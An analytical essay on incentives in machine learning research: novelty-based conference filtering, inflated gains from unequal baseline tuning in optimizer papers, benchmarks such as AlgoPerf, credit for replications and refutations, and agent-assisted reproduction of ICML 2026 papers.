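Conferences need a way to reject papers. ICLR received 19,494 submissions for 2026, compared with about 3,000 in 2021, and accepted 29% of those that reached a decision. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers. If neither conference considered novelty, authors could submit many re-runs of public code, which language models have made easy to produce and write up.

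Novelty is an unreliable filter, however. Afzal and colleagues had a language model compare reviewers' comments on the same paper, and by its count the reviewers reached the same conclusion about novelty only 63% of the time. ICLR's reviewers also do not seem to pick out the papers that later change the field's direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares 8,586 accepted papers with 13,716 rejected ones on disruptiveness, a measure based on later citations. The averages were almost identical (0.760 and 0.762), and slightly more of the rejected papers were in the top tenth. This result undercuts the idea that conferences must insist on novelty to find original work. It does not show that peer review is useless, because reviewers also screen for errors, which this measure ignores.

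Conferences can also limit the number of papers directly. ICLR 2027 allows authors at most one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. Such a limit reduces the reviewing load without favouring new methods over comparisons.

The other defence is that requiring novelty spreads researchers over more ideas. A reviewer who rejects the second version of an idea gives researchers a reason to work on a different one. Strevens made a similar argument for the priority rule. Duplication does happen; Karl and colleagues mention GoogLeNet and VGG, two similar image-recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel.

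But reviewers' tastes can also draw researchers to the same topics. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics at ICLR with ten established ones that were growing slowly or shrinking. In 2025, ICLR accepted 40.5% of papers on the fast-growing topics and 27.5% on the established ones. In 2026, the rates were 32.5% and 24.6%. Submissions on test-time scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers, rose from 34 to 323 in one year. However, the fast-growing topics may have attracted better papers, and the 2026 decisions were unusual because ICLR (2026) reset the scores and brought in new area chairs after a leak of reviewers' identities led to threats and attempted collusion.

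Old topics can also have above-average acceptance rates. Gradient descent, the subject closest to optimizer research, was among the ten established topics. ICLR accepted 34.9% of the papers on it in 2026, compared with a conference average of 28.5%.

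## State-of-the-art claims and unequal tuning

A method paper usually has to show that its method is both new and better than a baseline. The same author runs both methods and decides how long to tune each, and tends to spend more time on the new one.

### How tuning alone can create a lead

Suppose a student's new optimizer trains badly at first. The student fixes a bug, lowers the learning rate and tries again, and after a few weeks has run the method fifty times. For the AdamW baseline, the student copies settings from an earlier paper, tries a handful of learning rates and stops when the results look reasonable. The paper's table shows the best run of each. The student hasn't cheated, since most of the fifty runs were part of getting the idea to work.

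Tuning the baseline well takes a lot of work and can only make the paper less impressive. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to the numerical precision. In the blog post *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, the researcher Christopher Beckham writes that authors have a strong incentive to spend their whole tuning budget on their own algorithm, because the field puts so much emphasis on novelty.

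A small example shows how large the effect can be. Two methods are equally good. Whichever one the student runs, the score follows a normal distribution with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 50 runs will be 72.25 on average, and the best of 5 will be 71.16, so the paper reports a lead of about 1.09 points for a method that is no better. Each of the 55 runs is equally likely to be the best one, so the chance that the new method appears to win is 50/55, or 91%. The lead depends on how many tries the baseline gets:

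| Tries for the baseline (new method: 50) | Average lead of the new method (points) | Chance that the new method looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 98% |
| 5 | 1.09 | 91% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |

Twenty more runs of the baseline would remove about three-quarters of the false lead.

Whether the lead lasts when the models are run again depends on why the scores vary. If the variation is luck, such as the random numbers a model starts from, running the two winners again would give about 70 points for both. If it comes from the settings, some settings really are better, and the lead will remain however many times the models are re-run, until someone gives AdamW fifty tries too. In that case, a replication that re-runs the published code with the published settings would confirm the claim.

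Rankings of real optimizers also change with the number of settings tried. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimizers on nine training tasks, then estimated how well each optimizer would do if its user could try only some of them. With five tries or fewer, DiLoCo did best, because only 1% of its combinations failed badly. With more tries, Muon and NAdamW (a close relative of AdamW) overtook it, even though about 70% of their combinations failed. A paper could honestly report that DiLoCo beats Muon, or the reverse, depending on how many combinations it tried for each.

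Under a shared protocol, the student can't choose the budget. If the published lead came from tuning, the new method has an even chance of beating AdamW, and among ten equally good methods it has one chance in ten of coming first. The student has already published a win, so another would add little, while a loss would publicly contradict the paper. In the ten-group example, every group stayed out if the expected loss of credit was worth more than half a month of work.

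An author whose method really is better has less to fear from a coordinated comparison, but may not know the method is better, since the main evidence is a comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. If joining took an afternoon, confident authors would probably join, and staying out would look like an admission of weakness. When joining takes months, authors who stay out can explain their absence by saying they were busy.

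### Retests in open subfields

Researchers have found inflated gains in several subfields where the data were public and nobody had to guess how the methods worked.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by Lipton and Steinhardt, describes a 2018 retest of language models by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom. The inventors of several new designs had claimed that their designs gave better results. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the models equally, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Also in 2018, Sculley and colleagues argued in *Winner's Curse?* that the field's empirical rigour had not kept up with its pace. The title refers to the tendency to overestimate the best of many noisy results, as in the example above.

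*What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which means removing parameters from a network to make it smaller. The main problem was the lack of a common protocol. The papers used so many different combinations of data, networks and measures that Blalock and colleagues could not tell how much the field had progressed in three decades.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave and colleagues studied metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar images close together. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and colleagues gave old and new methods the same network and the same 50 rounds of automated tuning, and found only a marginal improvement. The earlier papers had shared data sets and a score, but each team had still decided how to run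 the older methods.

Reinforcement learning methods for training language models to reason have recently had a similar problem. A model attempts problems with known answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The natural baseline is the same model before this training. In the blog post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven popular papers. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the original model than its developers or other testers had. In some cases the original model, properly tested, did better than the trained one.

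In research on language model reasoning, the unequal treatment was in the testing more than the training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found that scores on mathematical tests depend on the prompt format, the random seed and even the hardware. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models under one standard set-up, most of the reinforcement learning methods produced modest gains, far below the original claims. The gains of models trained on worked examples held up better.

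### Optimizers for language models

The most thorough recent retests concern optimizers. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, keeping a change if it reduced the model's error by more than a small threshold. They continued until no change helped, rather than stopping after a fixed number of tries. AdamW had eight settings to tune. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they re-tuned only the settings whose best values had varied across the first six.

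Their results differ most from the earlier claims where the claims were largest:

| Optimizer | Earlier claim of speedup over AdamW | Speedup that Wen and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | Not significant (models under 0.5 billion parameters) |
| Mars, Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average for optimizers of this type |
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
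| SOAP | 1.4× | About 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |

The SOAP paper was among the few that tuned AdamW separately, and its claim was also the closest to the measured result, as would be expected if weak baselines had caused most of the exaggeration.

Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, another rival, works best with about six times as much weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) as AdamW. An author who copies AdamW's settings to Lion to be even-handed will make Lion look worse than it is.

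Researchers can tune methods unequally even in a paper whose main purpose is comparison. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) tested about a dozen optimizers on models of up to 720 million parameters and found that AdEMAMix and Mars did best. According to Wen and colleagues, Semenov's team carried some learning rates over from smaller models to the larger ones without retuning them for every optimizer. Pagliardini had helped to invent AdEMAMix. This doesn't show bias, but readers have to take the team's choices on trust.

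Such work can earn credit, at least when the results are surprising: ICLR accepted the paper by Wen and colleagues for its 2026 conference.

### The Sophia episode

Sophia is an optimizer that uses estimates of the error's curvature around the current parameters to decide how far to move each one. Its inventors reported in 2023 that it needed half as many training steps as AdamW to reach the same error. In June 2024 Keller Jordan, who later led the development of Muon, posted on Twitter that the AdamW baseline in the Sophia paper was badly tuned.

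Jordan never wrote this up. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Jordan's explanation was that the research community would not value a publication clarifying this detail. The finding therefore stayed on Twitter, where readers of the Sophia paper were unlikely to see it. Wen and colleagues' retest appeared about fifteen months after Jordan's post.

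Wen and colleagues give a slightly different account. They write that Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate correctly for their own set-up, but the program that fed text to the model did not shuffle it fully, and AdamW needs a much smaller learning rate on poorly shuffled text. With proper shuffling, AdamW can use a higher learning rate and Sophia's advantage disappears. The two accounts may be compatible, because anyone who tried the Sophia paper's AdamW settings on well-shuffled text would conclude that the baseline was under-tuned. Most of Wen and colleagues had helped to invent Sophia, so they had a reason to prefer their account, but they also published a disappointing result that they had a reason to withhold.

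The episode is good evidence that expected credit can stop a researcher from publishing a correction, though it rests on one researcher's stated reason. Jordan may also have found other work more interesting, such as inventing Muon. A common protocol would have made the cause easier to find, because Sophia and AdamW would have been compared on the same shuffled text from the start.

### AlgoPerf

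AlgoPerf, the contest among optimizers, is the subfield's closest equivalent to AMIP. A working group of researchers from companies and universities developed it under MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first competition.

Entrants submitted a complete training algorithm, including instructions for tuning it. The organisers ran each entry on eight tasks, such as translation, speech recognition and image classification, and measured how long it took to reach a target level of performance. All runs used identical machines with eight graphics chips (GPUs). The organisers also used six altered versions of the tasks, which entrants had not seen, to discourage them from fitting their algorithms too closely to the public ones.

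The competition had two sets of rules. Under the first, entrants specified a range of settings, and the organisers drew five combinations from it for each task and counted the fastest. They repeated this five times and took the median. Under the second, an algorithm got no outside tuning, and any tuning it did itself counted towards its training time. These rules prevented anyone from giving a favoured algorithm more tuning trials than its rivals during scoring, but entrants could still prepare for months beforehand.

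The score rewards reliability. Let *ρ*(*τ*) be the share of tasks that an entry completes within *τ* times the fastest entry's time. The score is the average of *ρ*(*τ*) as *τ* goes from 1 to 4:

score = (1/3) ∫<sub>1</sub><sup>4</sup> *ρ*(*τ*) d*τ*.

An algorithm that is fastest on half the tasks and fails on the others scores 0.5, while one that always takes twice as long as the fastest scores 0.67.

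Ten teams submitted 18 entries, 15 of which could be scored. The teams included researchers from Meta, Google, Samsung, the University of Cambridge and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. An entry based on Distributed Shampoo won under the first set of rules, training about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a carefully tuned NAdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the second set, improving on a separate baseline by 8%.

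Nine of the 15 scored entries did worse than their baseline, while none of the method papers surveyed by Boulesteix and colleagues reported such a result. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, since MLCommons deliberately made its baselines hard to beat and some entries were experiments. But they suggest that authors who let someone else run the baseline risk doing worse than it.

Several of the organisers at Google submitted their own entries, which came third and fifth under the first set of rules, and the winning team from Meta included a co-author of the competition paper. These conflicts of interest mattered less because the rules were fixed and MLCommons published every entry's code and its results on each task, so outsiders could examine more than the final ranks.

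A university group could hardly have paid for this comparison from its own budget. Scoring one entry under the first set of rules took about 3,469 hours, or nearly five months, on a single eight-GPU machine, and the whole competition took about 49,240 hours. Google provided the computing, and MLCommons funded a $50,000 prize pool, of which it awarded $25,000. This fits the prediction that comparisons appear where someone other than the researchers pays for them.

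*Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning* (Anil, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presented an early version of Distributed Shampoo. Schaeffer and colleagues note that ICLR, by contrast, rejected this paper in 2021. The method later won a shared test. The reviewers weren't necessarily wrong at the time, though, because the winning code came from Meta after several years of further work by a different team. Anil was on both of the Google teams that it beat.

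Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues report on a newer round, which compared 13 entries on nine tasks without outside tuning, again using computing granted by Google. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again. AdEMAMix came second. It adds a long memory of past updates to AdamW and switches it on gradually. The entrants had set this to take 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the added memory had little effect and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW.

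A version of AdEMAMix that did use its long memory came twelfth, but on language modelling it reached the target in 27% of the allotted time, compared with 38% for the baseline. So Semenov and colleagues may well have been right to rank it highly for language models, even if it does poorly on other tasks. A single published table of wins would have made this difference between tasks hard to notice.

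Results for the Muon optimizer illustrate how much tuning still matters. Two Muon entries scored 0.28 and 0.42. When Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues changed the differences between the entries one at a time, better settings accounted for about 0.11 of the 0.14 gap, while faster code and a different software framework accounted for only about 0.03.

### Open competition as an alternative

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho argues that machine learning already has something better than organised comparison. Researchers share data, share code that others can run, and compete on common tests, a format with roots in government-run evaluations. Donoho calls the result frictionless reproducibility. Anyone can run the best existing method in minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. On this view, progress is fast without a committee to agree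 a protocol, and the lack of AMIP-style projects is a sign of health.

The nanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan started, supports this view. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible, and each new record becomes the baseline for the next. When Muon set a record in October 2024, anyone who suspected that AdamW had been badly tuned could have tried to take the record by switching back. The next twelve records, by seven different researchers, all kept Muon. Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, was later trained with a variant of it.

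In most of the speedrun, entrants can change the model and the optimizer together, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a newer track that fixes the data and the model and counts only training steps. The company set AI agents to work on it and found them very good at searching for better settings, though poor at coming up with new ideas. Agents like these should make it much easier to tune a baseline properly, since they would use computing time but little of a researcher's time. But they will also tune the new method, so someone still has to make the tuning budgets equal.

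Metric learning had open data and common tests, but exaggerated claims persisted there for years. It probably differs from speedrunning in who gains from a better baseline. A speedrunner who improves an old method gets the record, while a metric learning researcher who did so ended up with a less impressive paper. Donoho's argument therefore holds best where anyone can afford to re-run the leading method and gets credit for beating it, even with old techniques. Donoho evidently sees gaps too, since he and Schaeffer co-wrote the proposal for a track devoted to refutations.

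Competition of this kind also needs cheap experiments. A record speedrun now takes a few minutes, but few people can afford to train models with several billion parameters just to check an optimizer. Wen and colleagues predicted from smaller runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, with the usual amount of data for a model that size. NVIDIA researchers found in *Beyond AdamW* that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of words and word fragments. The two results may not conflict, since NVIDIA modified SOAP and used much more data, but outsiders have no speedrun at that scale to check this.

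## Credit for repeating other people's work

Anyone who suspects that a paper's baseline was badly tuned can retest it if the models are small enough. Researchers are more likely to do so if a retest earns them credit, such as publication in a respected venue, citations, and help in getting a job or a grant.

Joining a coordinated comparison is much the same work as replicating a study, because researchers carefully run known methods rather than invent new ones. A field that gives little credit for replications will probably give little for comparisons too.

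### Two kinds of credit

People often confuse credit for replicating a result with credit for making one's own work reproducible. The inventor of a method earns the second kind by releasing code and data that let others get the same result. Someone who then runs the code may get no credit. The word "reproducibility" covers both activities, among other things. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) found that the word's meaning is often unclear in papers on the subject, and divided the research into eight areas.

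A field can reward authors for making their work look reproducible without rewarding anyone for checking it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent read the code behind 100 randomly chosen experimental papers. Authors had released code for 87 of them, but there were only 8 for which the agent could find the code that produced every result it traced. Most of the 609 problems it reported were missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them wrong. Conferences ask authors to complete reproducibility checklists, but reviewers rarely have time to check the answers against the code.

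Papers can also collect citations even when others can't reproduce their results. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning a document into a list of numbers. It has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Many of the citing papers may cite it only for the idea or as a baseline. But anyone who wants to know whether the results can be reproduced has to piece the answer together from comments scattered across the internet, as two researchers did in 2023.

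A critique may get far fewer citations than the paper it criticises. The well-known 2019 paper "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" offered an explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. A published critique, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", has 2% as many citations. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this as evidence that critiques in less traditional venues go unseen. This is a single case, and critics tend to choose famous papers, so 2% of the original's citations could still be more than an ordinary paper gets. A fairer test would compare the citations of critiques with those of the method papers the critics could have written instead.

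Where researchers publish matters a great deal for their careers. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more"), a 2026 Chinese news article from Huxiu, reports an OpenAI researcher's complaint that papers at the top conferences contain too much exaggeration and fakery. Yet according to the article, the leading AI companies still treat those papers as a main credential when they hire. A student who spends months on a replication therefore needs it to count for nearly as much as a top-conference paper.

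### From classroom exercise to conference track

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR in 2018 as a small experiment. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what they found. It worked well as a teaching exercise, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around it.

In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers write that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such studies, which propose no new architecture, set no record and introduce no data set. They tried to make up for this by moving to more prominent venues:

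| Edition | Journal | Where authors presented their work |
|---|---|---|
| Early editions | ReScience, an open journal for replications in computational science | Mainly workshops alongside conferences |
| 2022 | ReScience | Poster sessions at NeurIPS |
| 2023 | TMLR | Poster sessions at NeurIPS |
| 2025 | TMLR | MLRC's own one-day conference at Princeton |
| 2026 | TMLR | An official track at NeurIPS |

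A replication in the 2026 reproducibility track earns less credit than a normal NeurIPS paper. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires it to pass TMLR's full review first, after which the MLRC committee mainly checks that it fits the track. Authors present their work alongside the main-track papers in Sydney in December 2026. But the papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's, so on a CV they count as TMLR papers with a NeurIPS presentation.

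Authors who go through TMLR first can submit when they are ready and revise after expert feedback, and their work does not have to be novel. But TMLR could already certify its best papers for presentation at a large conference, and NeurIPS does not let one paper use both routes. The new track therefore probably helps most with replications that are sound but would not have earned that certification.

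NeurIPS also limits the track to claims published since 2025. A retest of Sophia's original 2023 claim would be out of scope, even though Wen and colleagues did not publish theirs until 2025. Flaws in a baseline can take years to find, and an optimizer that people still use is worth testing however old it is.

In other respects the rules suit comparisons quite well. NeurIPS welcomes studies of a set of related papers and values confirmations as much as failures to replicate. A team that retested ten recent optimizers could submit its results even if the ranking surprised nobody, though an unsurprising ranking would be a weakness in the other NeurIPS tracks. Ten groups that ran a coordinated comparison could also submit, but they would share one TMLR paper.

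### A track for refutations

A result can be reproducible and still mislead. Several papers, including one in *Nature*, predicted that generative models would quickly get worse as developers trained them on the output of earlier models. In those experiments, each new model learned only from the previous model's output. When other researchers mixed real data with the synthetic data, the models got little or no worse. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom wrote those rebuttals, conclude that the field needs to reward criticism more broadly than MLRC does. In 2025 they proposed that the large conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track.

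They argue that reviewers can miss deep flaws before a conference accepts a paper, because finding one can take much longer than the few weeks they have. These reviewers are volunteers, or authors whom the conference requires to review. After acceptance, a journal could publish a correction or force a retraction, but the large machine learning conferences have no editorial board to do either. The conferences leave the decision to the paper's authors, who rarely withdraw anything.

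A critic can submit to the main track, where the reviewers may not care about the criticised paper or may have ties to it. Otherwise, the critic can post on a blog or social media, where no independent expert checks the criticism and the authors can ignore it. Under the proposal, critiques would have their own reviewing standards, and the criticised authors would take part in the review. The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper, much as journals link corrections.

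To show what a submission might look like, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote one about min-p, a rule for choosing the next word from a language model's predicted probabilities. The min-p paper was presented as a talk at ICLR 2025 and was the conference's 18th highest-scoring submission. Schaeffer recounts in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (2026) that a labmate spent three months trying to improve on min-p, then discovered that almost any such rule could look like the state of the art if nobody controlled for tuning. The team looked more closely at the min-p paper and concluded that its evidence did not support its main claim. If someone had already compared these rules with equal tuning, the labmate would have saved three months, which is the kind of saving the ten-group example assumes.

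One objection to the proposal is that important critiques already get through. In 2021 NeurIPS gave an award to a paper by Agarwal and colleagues that re-examined prominent reinforcement learning work from the previous six years and found that many of the methods did not deliver the improvements claimed for them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are harder on critiques than on other papers, and that this critique came only after the field had wasted years. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. For example, one critic chose TMLR because it invites replications and still had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers.

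A special track might also attract nitpicking and feuds, or publish refutations that are wrong. One team of critics announced that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Involving the original authors in the review could catch such errors, but they also have a motive to block a good critique.

NeurIPS's MLRC track provides part of what Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. It accepts failed replications and tests of whether a result holds in new settings, but it does not cover some other kinds of criticism, such as an argument that a theorem rests on an unrealistic assumption.

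A refutations track would give no credit to a coordinated comparison that confirmed the usual ranking, because Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers to judge a critique partly by how far it changes the field's beliefs. But the track might make groups less afraid to join a comparison. In one version of the ten-group example, groups stayed out because results from a common protocol might contradict their published claims. If critics had good reason to retest those claims anyway, staying out would offer less protection.

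### What changes when agents do the work

Replications might not need much credit if they took little work. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, and the research site alphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the event ran from 15 July to 2 August. Participants chose a paper, had an agent test its claims one by one, and published a logbook of the experiments, simplifications, failures and results.

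Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. The agents verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266 (12%). In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was false or in dispute. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

The participants had little to gain by the usual academic measures. The main prizes totaled $4,000 in computing credit, at $500 to $2,000 each, and everyone with at least one verified logbook got a certificate. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) also offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who asked for it. More than a thousand people took part anyway. That fits the idea that groups need less academic credit when the work takes little effort, though some participants may just have wanted to try their agents.

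For each claim, Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one point for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale, and nothing otherwise. This removed a familiar bias toward one outcome, since an entrant gained as much by confirming a paper as by refuting it. The psychology journal that Romero describes, by contrast, rejected replications whether they confirmed or refuted the original result.

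But the points rewarded quantity. A commenter who had rebuilt the ranking from the public data replied to ProCreations, who finished second. The leader had 363 scored logbooks and ProCreations had 352, or nearly 19 a day each. Together, the two produced about a tenth of all the logbooks.

Easy checks could also earn as many points as hard ones. In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations declared six claims of one paper false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. For instance, the paper reported a 45% drop that the logbook calculated as about 35%. Such a correction is useful if it is right, but it earns as much as checking a claim that takes days of training to test. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tested a paper about recommending AI agents by having a small language model solve five maths problems, and expected five points for this as a toy reproduction.

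Kohrt and colleagues' simulated labs had a similar problem. Journals accepted every replication, however careless, so replications multiplied. Hugging Face guarded against this by having people verify the winning entries and by reserving two of the prizes for individual high-quality logbooks.

### Conflicting verdicts

The language model GLM-5.2 judged every logbook. The commenter who replied to ProCreations found 405 claims that the model had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. These claims came from 240 papers, almost the same number as Abid's 242. Another participant's agent had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified.

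These contradictions can arise without a mistake by the judge. One paper stated a mathematical result for values of a parameter, α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations found that the result failed at 2/3. Another entrant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge assessed each logbook by the evidence in it, so it accepted both conclusions. A common protocol would have specified which values both entrants should test.

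The event still turned up real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, counterexamples that appeared only in longer experiments, and a paper whose code minimised a different quantity from the one in its theory. Some authors contacted by the organisers have confirmed the findings and begun to correct their papers. Human reviewers overturned some of the claimed falsifications. Abid concludes that agents can help replication keep up with the number of new papers, but people still need to look for faulty assumptions and interpret long runs.

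Agents save labour, but computing still costs money. SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions. Huxiu reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions, reproducing more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only 8. The median cost of reproducing a paper in full was about $8,900, and the cost exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers. At the median cost, the $15,000 that Hugging Face offered in $20 credits would have paid for fewer than two full reproductions.

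We can't tell from SAI's 8 papers or Hugging Face's 266 how many papers are right, because a claim can be true even if a file needed to test it is missing. SAI often ran into missing files, incomplete instructions, broken software dependencies or models no longer online. Abid likewise attributes many of the inconclusive results to missing materials and small-scale tests.

Agents may be able to find such obstacles before publication. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,149 papers, using problems that people had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. For about 90% of the papers, the best agent found an obstacle that a person had also reported. If authors ran such checks, other groups would have less trouble running their methods for a replication or a comparison.

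### Reproducing claims and comparing methods

Even if agents reproduced every paper at ICML, nobody would know which methods were best. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents, the task is to reproduce a given paper's main claims. The agent compares its result with the number in that paper and has no reason to run other methods unless the paper includes them as baselines.

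Suppose one paper reports that its optimizer trains a model 20% faster than AdamW, and another reports 30% for a different optimizer. The first used a small model with a well-tuned AdamW, and the second used a larger model with AdamW settings from an old recipe. Agents could verify both claims, but a reader who concluded that the second optimizer was better might well be wrong. Agents could also confirm the results from Wen's team and Semenov's team exactly, and the two sets of results would still conflict on whether Mars beats Muon.

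A successful reproduction can make an unfair comparison look more reliable. If a method beat the baseline because it was tuned more, an agent that re-runs the published settings will reproduce that lead. An agent whose task is to match the published number has no need to search for better baseline settings.

Hugging Face also let entrants replace a commercial language model with a similar open one when the model was not the paper's own contribution, and still counted the result as a full reproduction. The substitution lowers costs, and a finding that also holds with a different model is more convincing. In a comparison, however, the substitution would break the rule of common inputs unless every method used the same replacement.

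Organisers could instead have agents test ten methods under one protocol, with the same tuning budget for each. This could change incentives a lot. In the ten-group example, joining took three months of work and earned credit worth one month. If agents cut the work to a week, the credit alone would make joining worthwhile, and all ten groups would join. This assumes that people give as much credit for a comparison when agents did most of the work, which they may not.

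Fear of a bad result would matter less too. Suppose each group again expects to lose a month's worth of credit, on average, when the comparison tests its published claim. When joining took three months of work, it was never worthwhile. If it takes a week, joining sets the group back only a quarter of a month, so the group should join if it sees more than a 10% chance (0.25 ÷ 2.5) that exactly five others will. But agents also make it easier for each group to re-run rival methods alone, so a shared comparison saves less. If that saving fell below a quarter of a month, the groups would stay out again.

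An organiser could also leave the groups out and have agents run all ten methods. This neutral comparison study would be very useful if the agents tuned every method well. But an inventor whose method came last could object that the agent had used it badly, and the 405 contradictory verdicts suggest that they would sometimes be right. In a coordinated comparison, the inventors agree to the protocol beforehand and run their own methods, with or without agents, so they have fewer grounds to object to the result.

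## Project length and the conference calendar

For incentives, a project's length is the time from starting work to receiving credit for it. If a student starts an optimizer paper in November, submits it in January and learns in late April that a conference has accepted it, the project took six months. No matter how much of the work AI agents do, ten groups still need time to agree on a protocol, and reviewers still need time to judge the result.

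The length of a job or grant limits how long a project can take, because credit that arrives after the contract ends comes too late for the next job application. Within that limit, project length can vary, since a five-year PhD can hold many short projects or a few long ones.

### Three deadlines a year

The three large conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each take papers once a year. Their dates come from ICLR's *Call for Papers*, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* and ICML's equivalent pages, except for ICML's 2026 decision date, which comes from AI Scholar's conference listing, *ICML 2026*.

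| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 25 January 2026 | 18 weeks |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 13 weeks |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 20 weeks |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 12 weeks |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 14 weeks |

In 2026, each conference's decisions were due within a week before the next conference's deadline. Researchers can therefore resubmit a rejected paper almost at once, though they may have to register an abstract before they know the decision. Because a finished paper rarely waits long to be submitted, most of the difference in project length between a method paper and a comparison comes from the work itself.

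Fixed deadlines are harder for a large collaboration to meet, however. ICML gives no extensions, and authors who miss one deadline wait 14 to 20 weeks for the next. If each of ten groups independently has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 35% (0.9<sup>10</sup>). The organisers can publish without the late groups, but then the comparison covers fewer methods.

TMLR's rolling submission avoids this problem. The NeurIPS reproducibility track is nearly as flexible, since it takes papers submitted to TMLR any time between June 2025 and the end of September 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026).

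### How long researchers and grants last

PhD students have the most time of anyone without a permanent job. People who received US doctorates in computer and information science in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years to finish after starting their doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. About 17 main-conference deadlines pass in that time. British degrees are shorter. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*, for example, lasts four years full-time.

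Postdoctoral researchers usually have less time. Stanford AI Lab's *SAIL Postdoctoral Fellows* offers two years of funding. In March 2026, King's College London (2026) advertised a technical AI safety post funded by a single grant, with a contract that ends on 31 October 2027. Someone who started on 1 May 2026 would have 18 months.

AI safety also relies on fellowships that last only a few months:

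- MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, ran its autumn 2026 programme for ten weeks. Its winter programme lasts 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 or 12 months. About 80% of recent applicants got one.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and aims at a public output such as a paper. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. The Anthropic pilot lasted six months.
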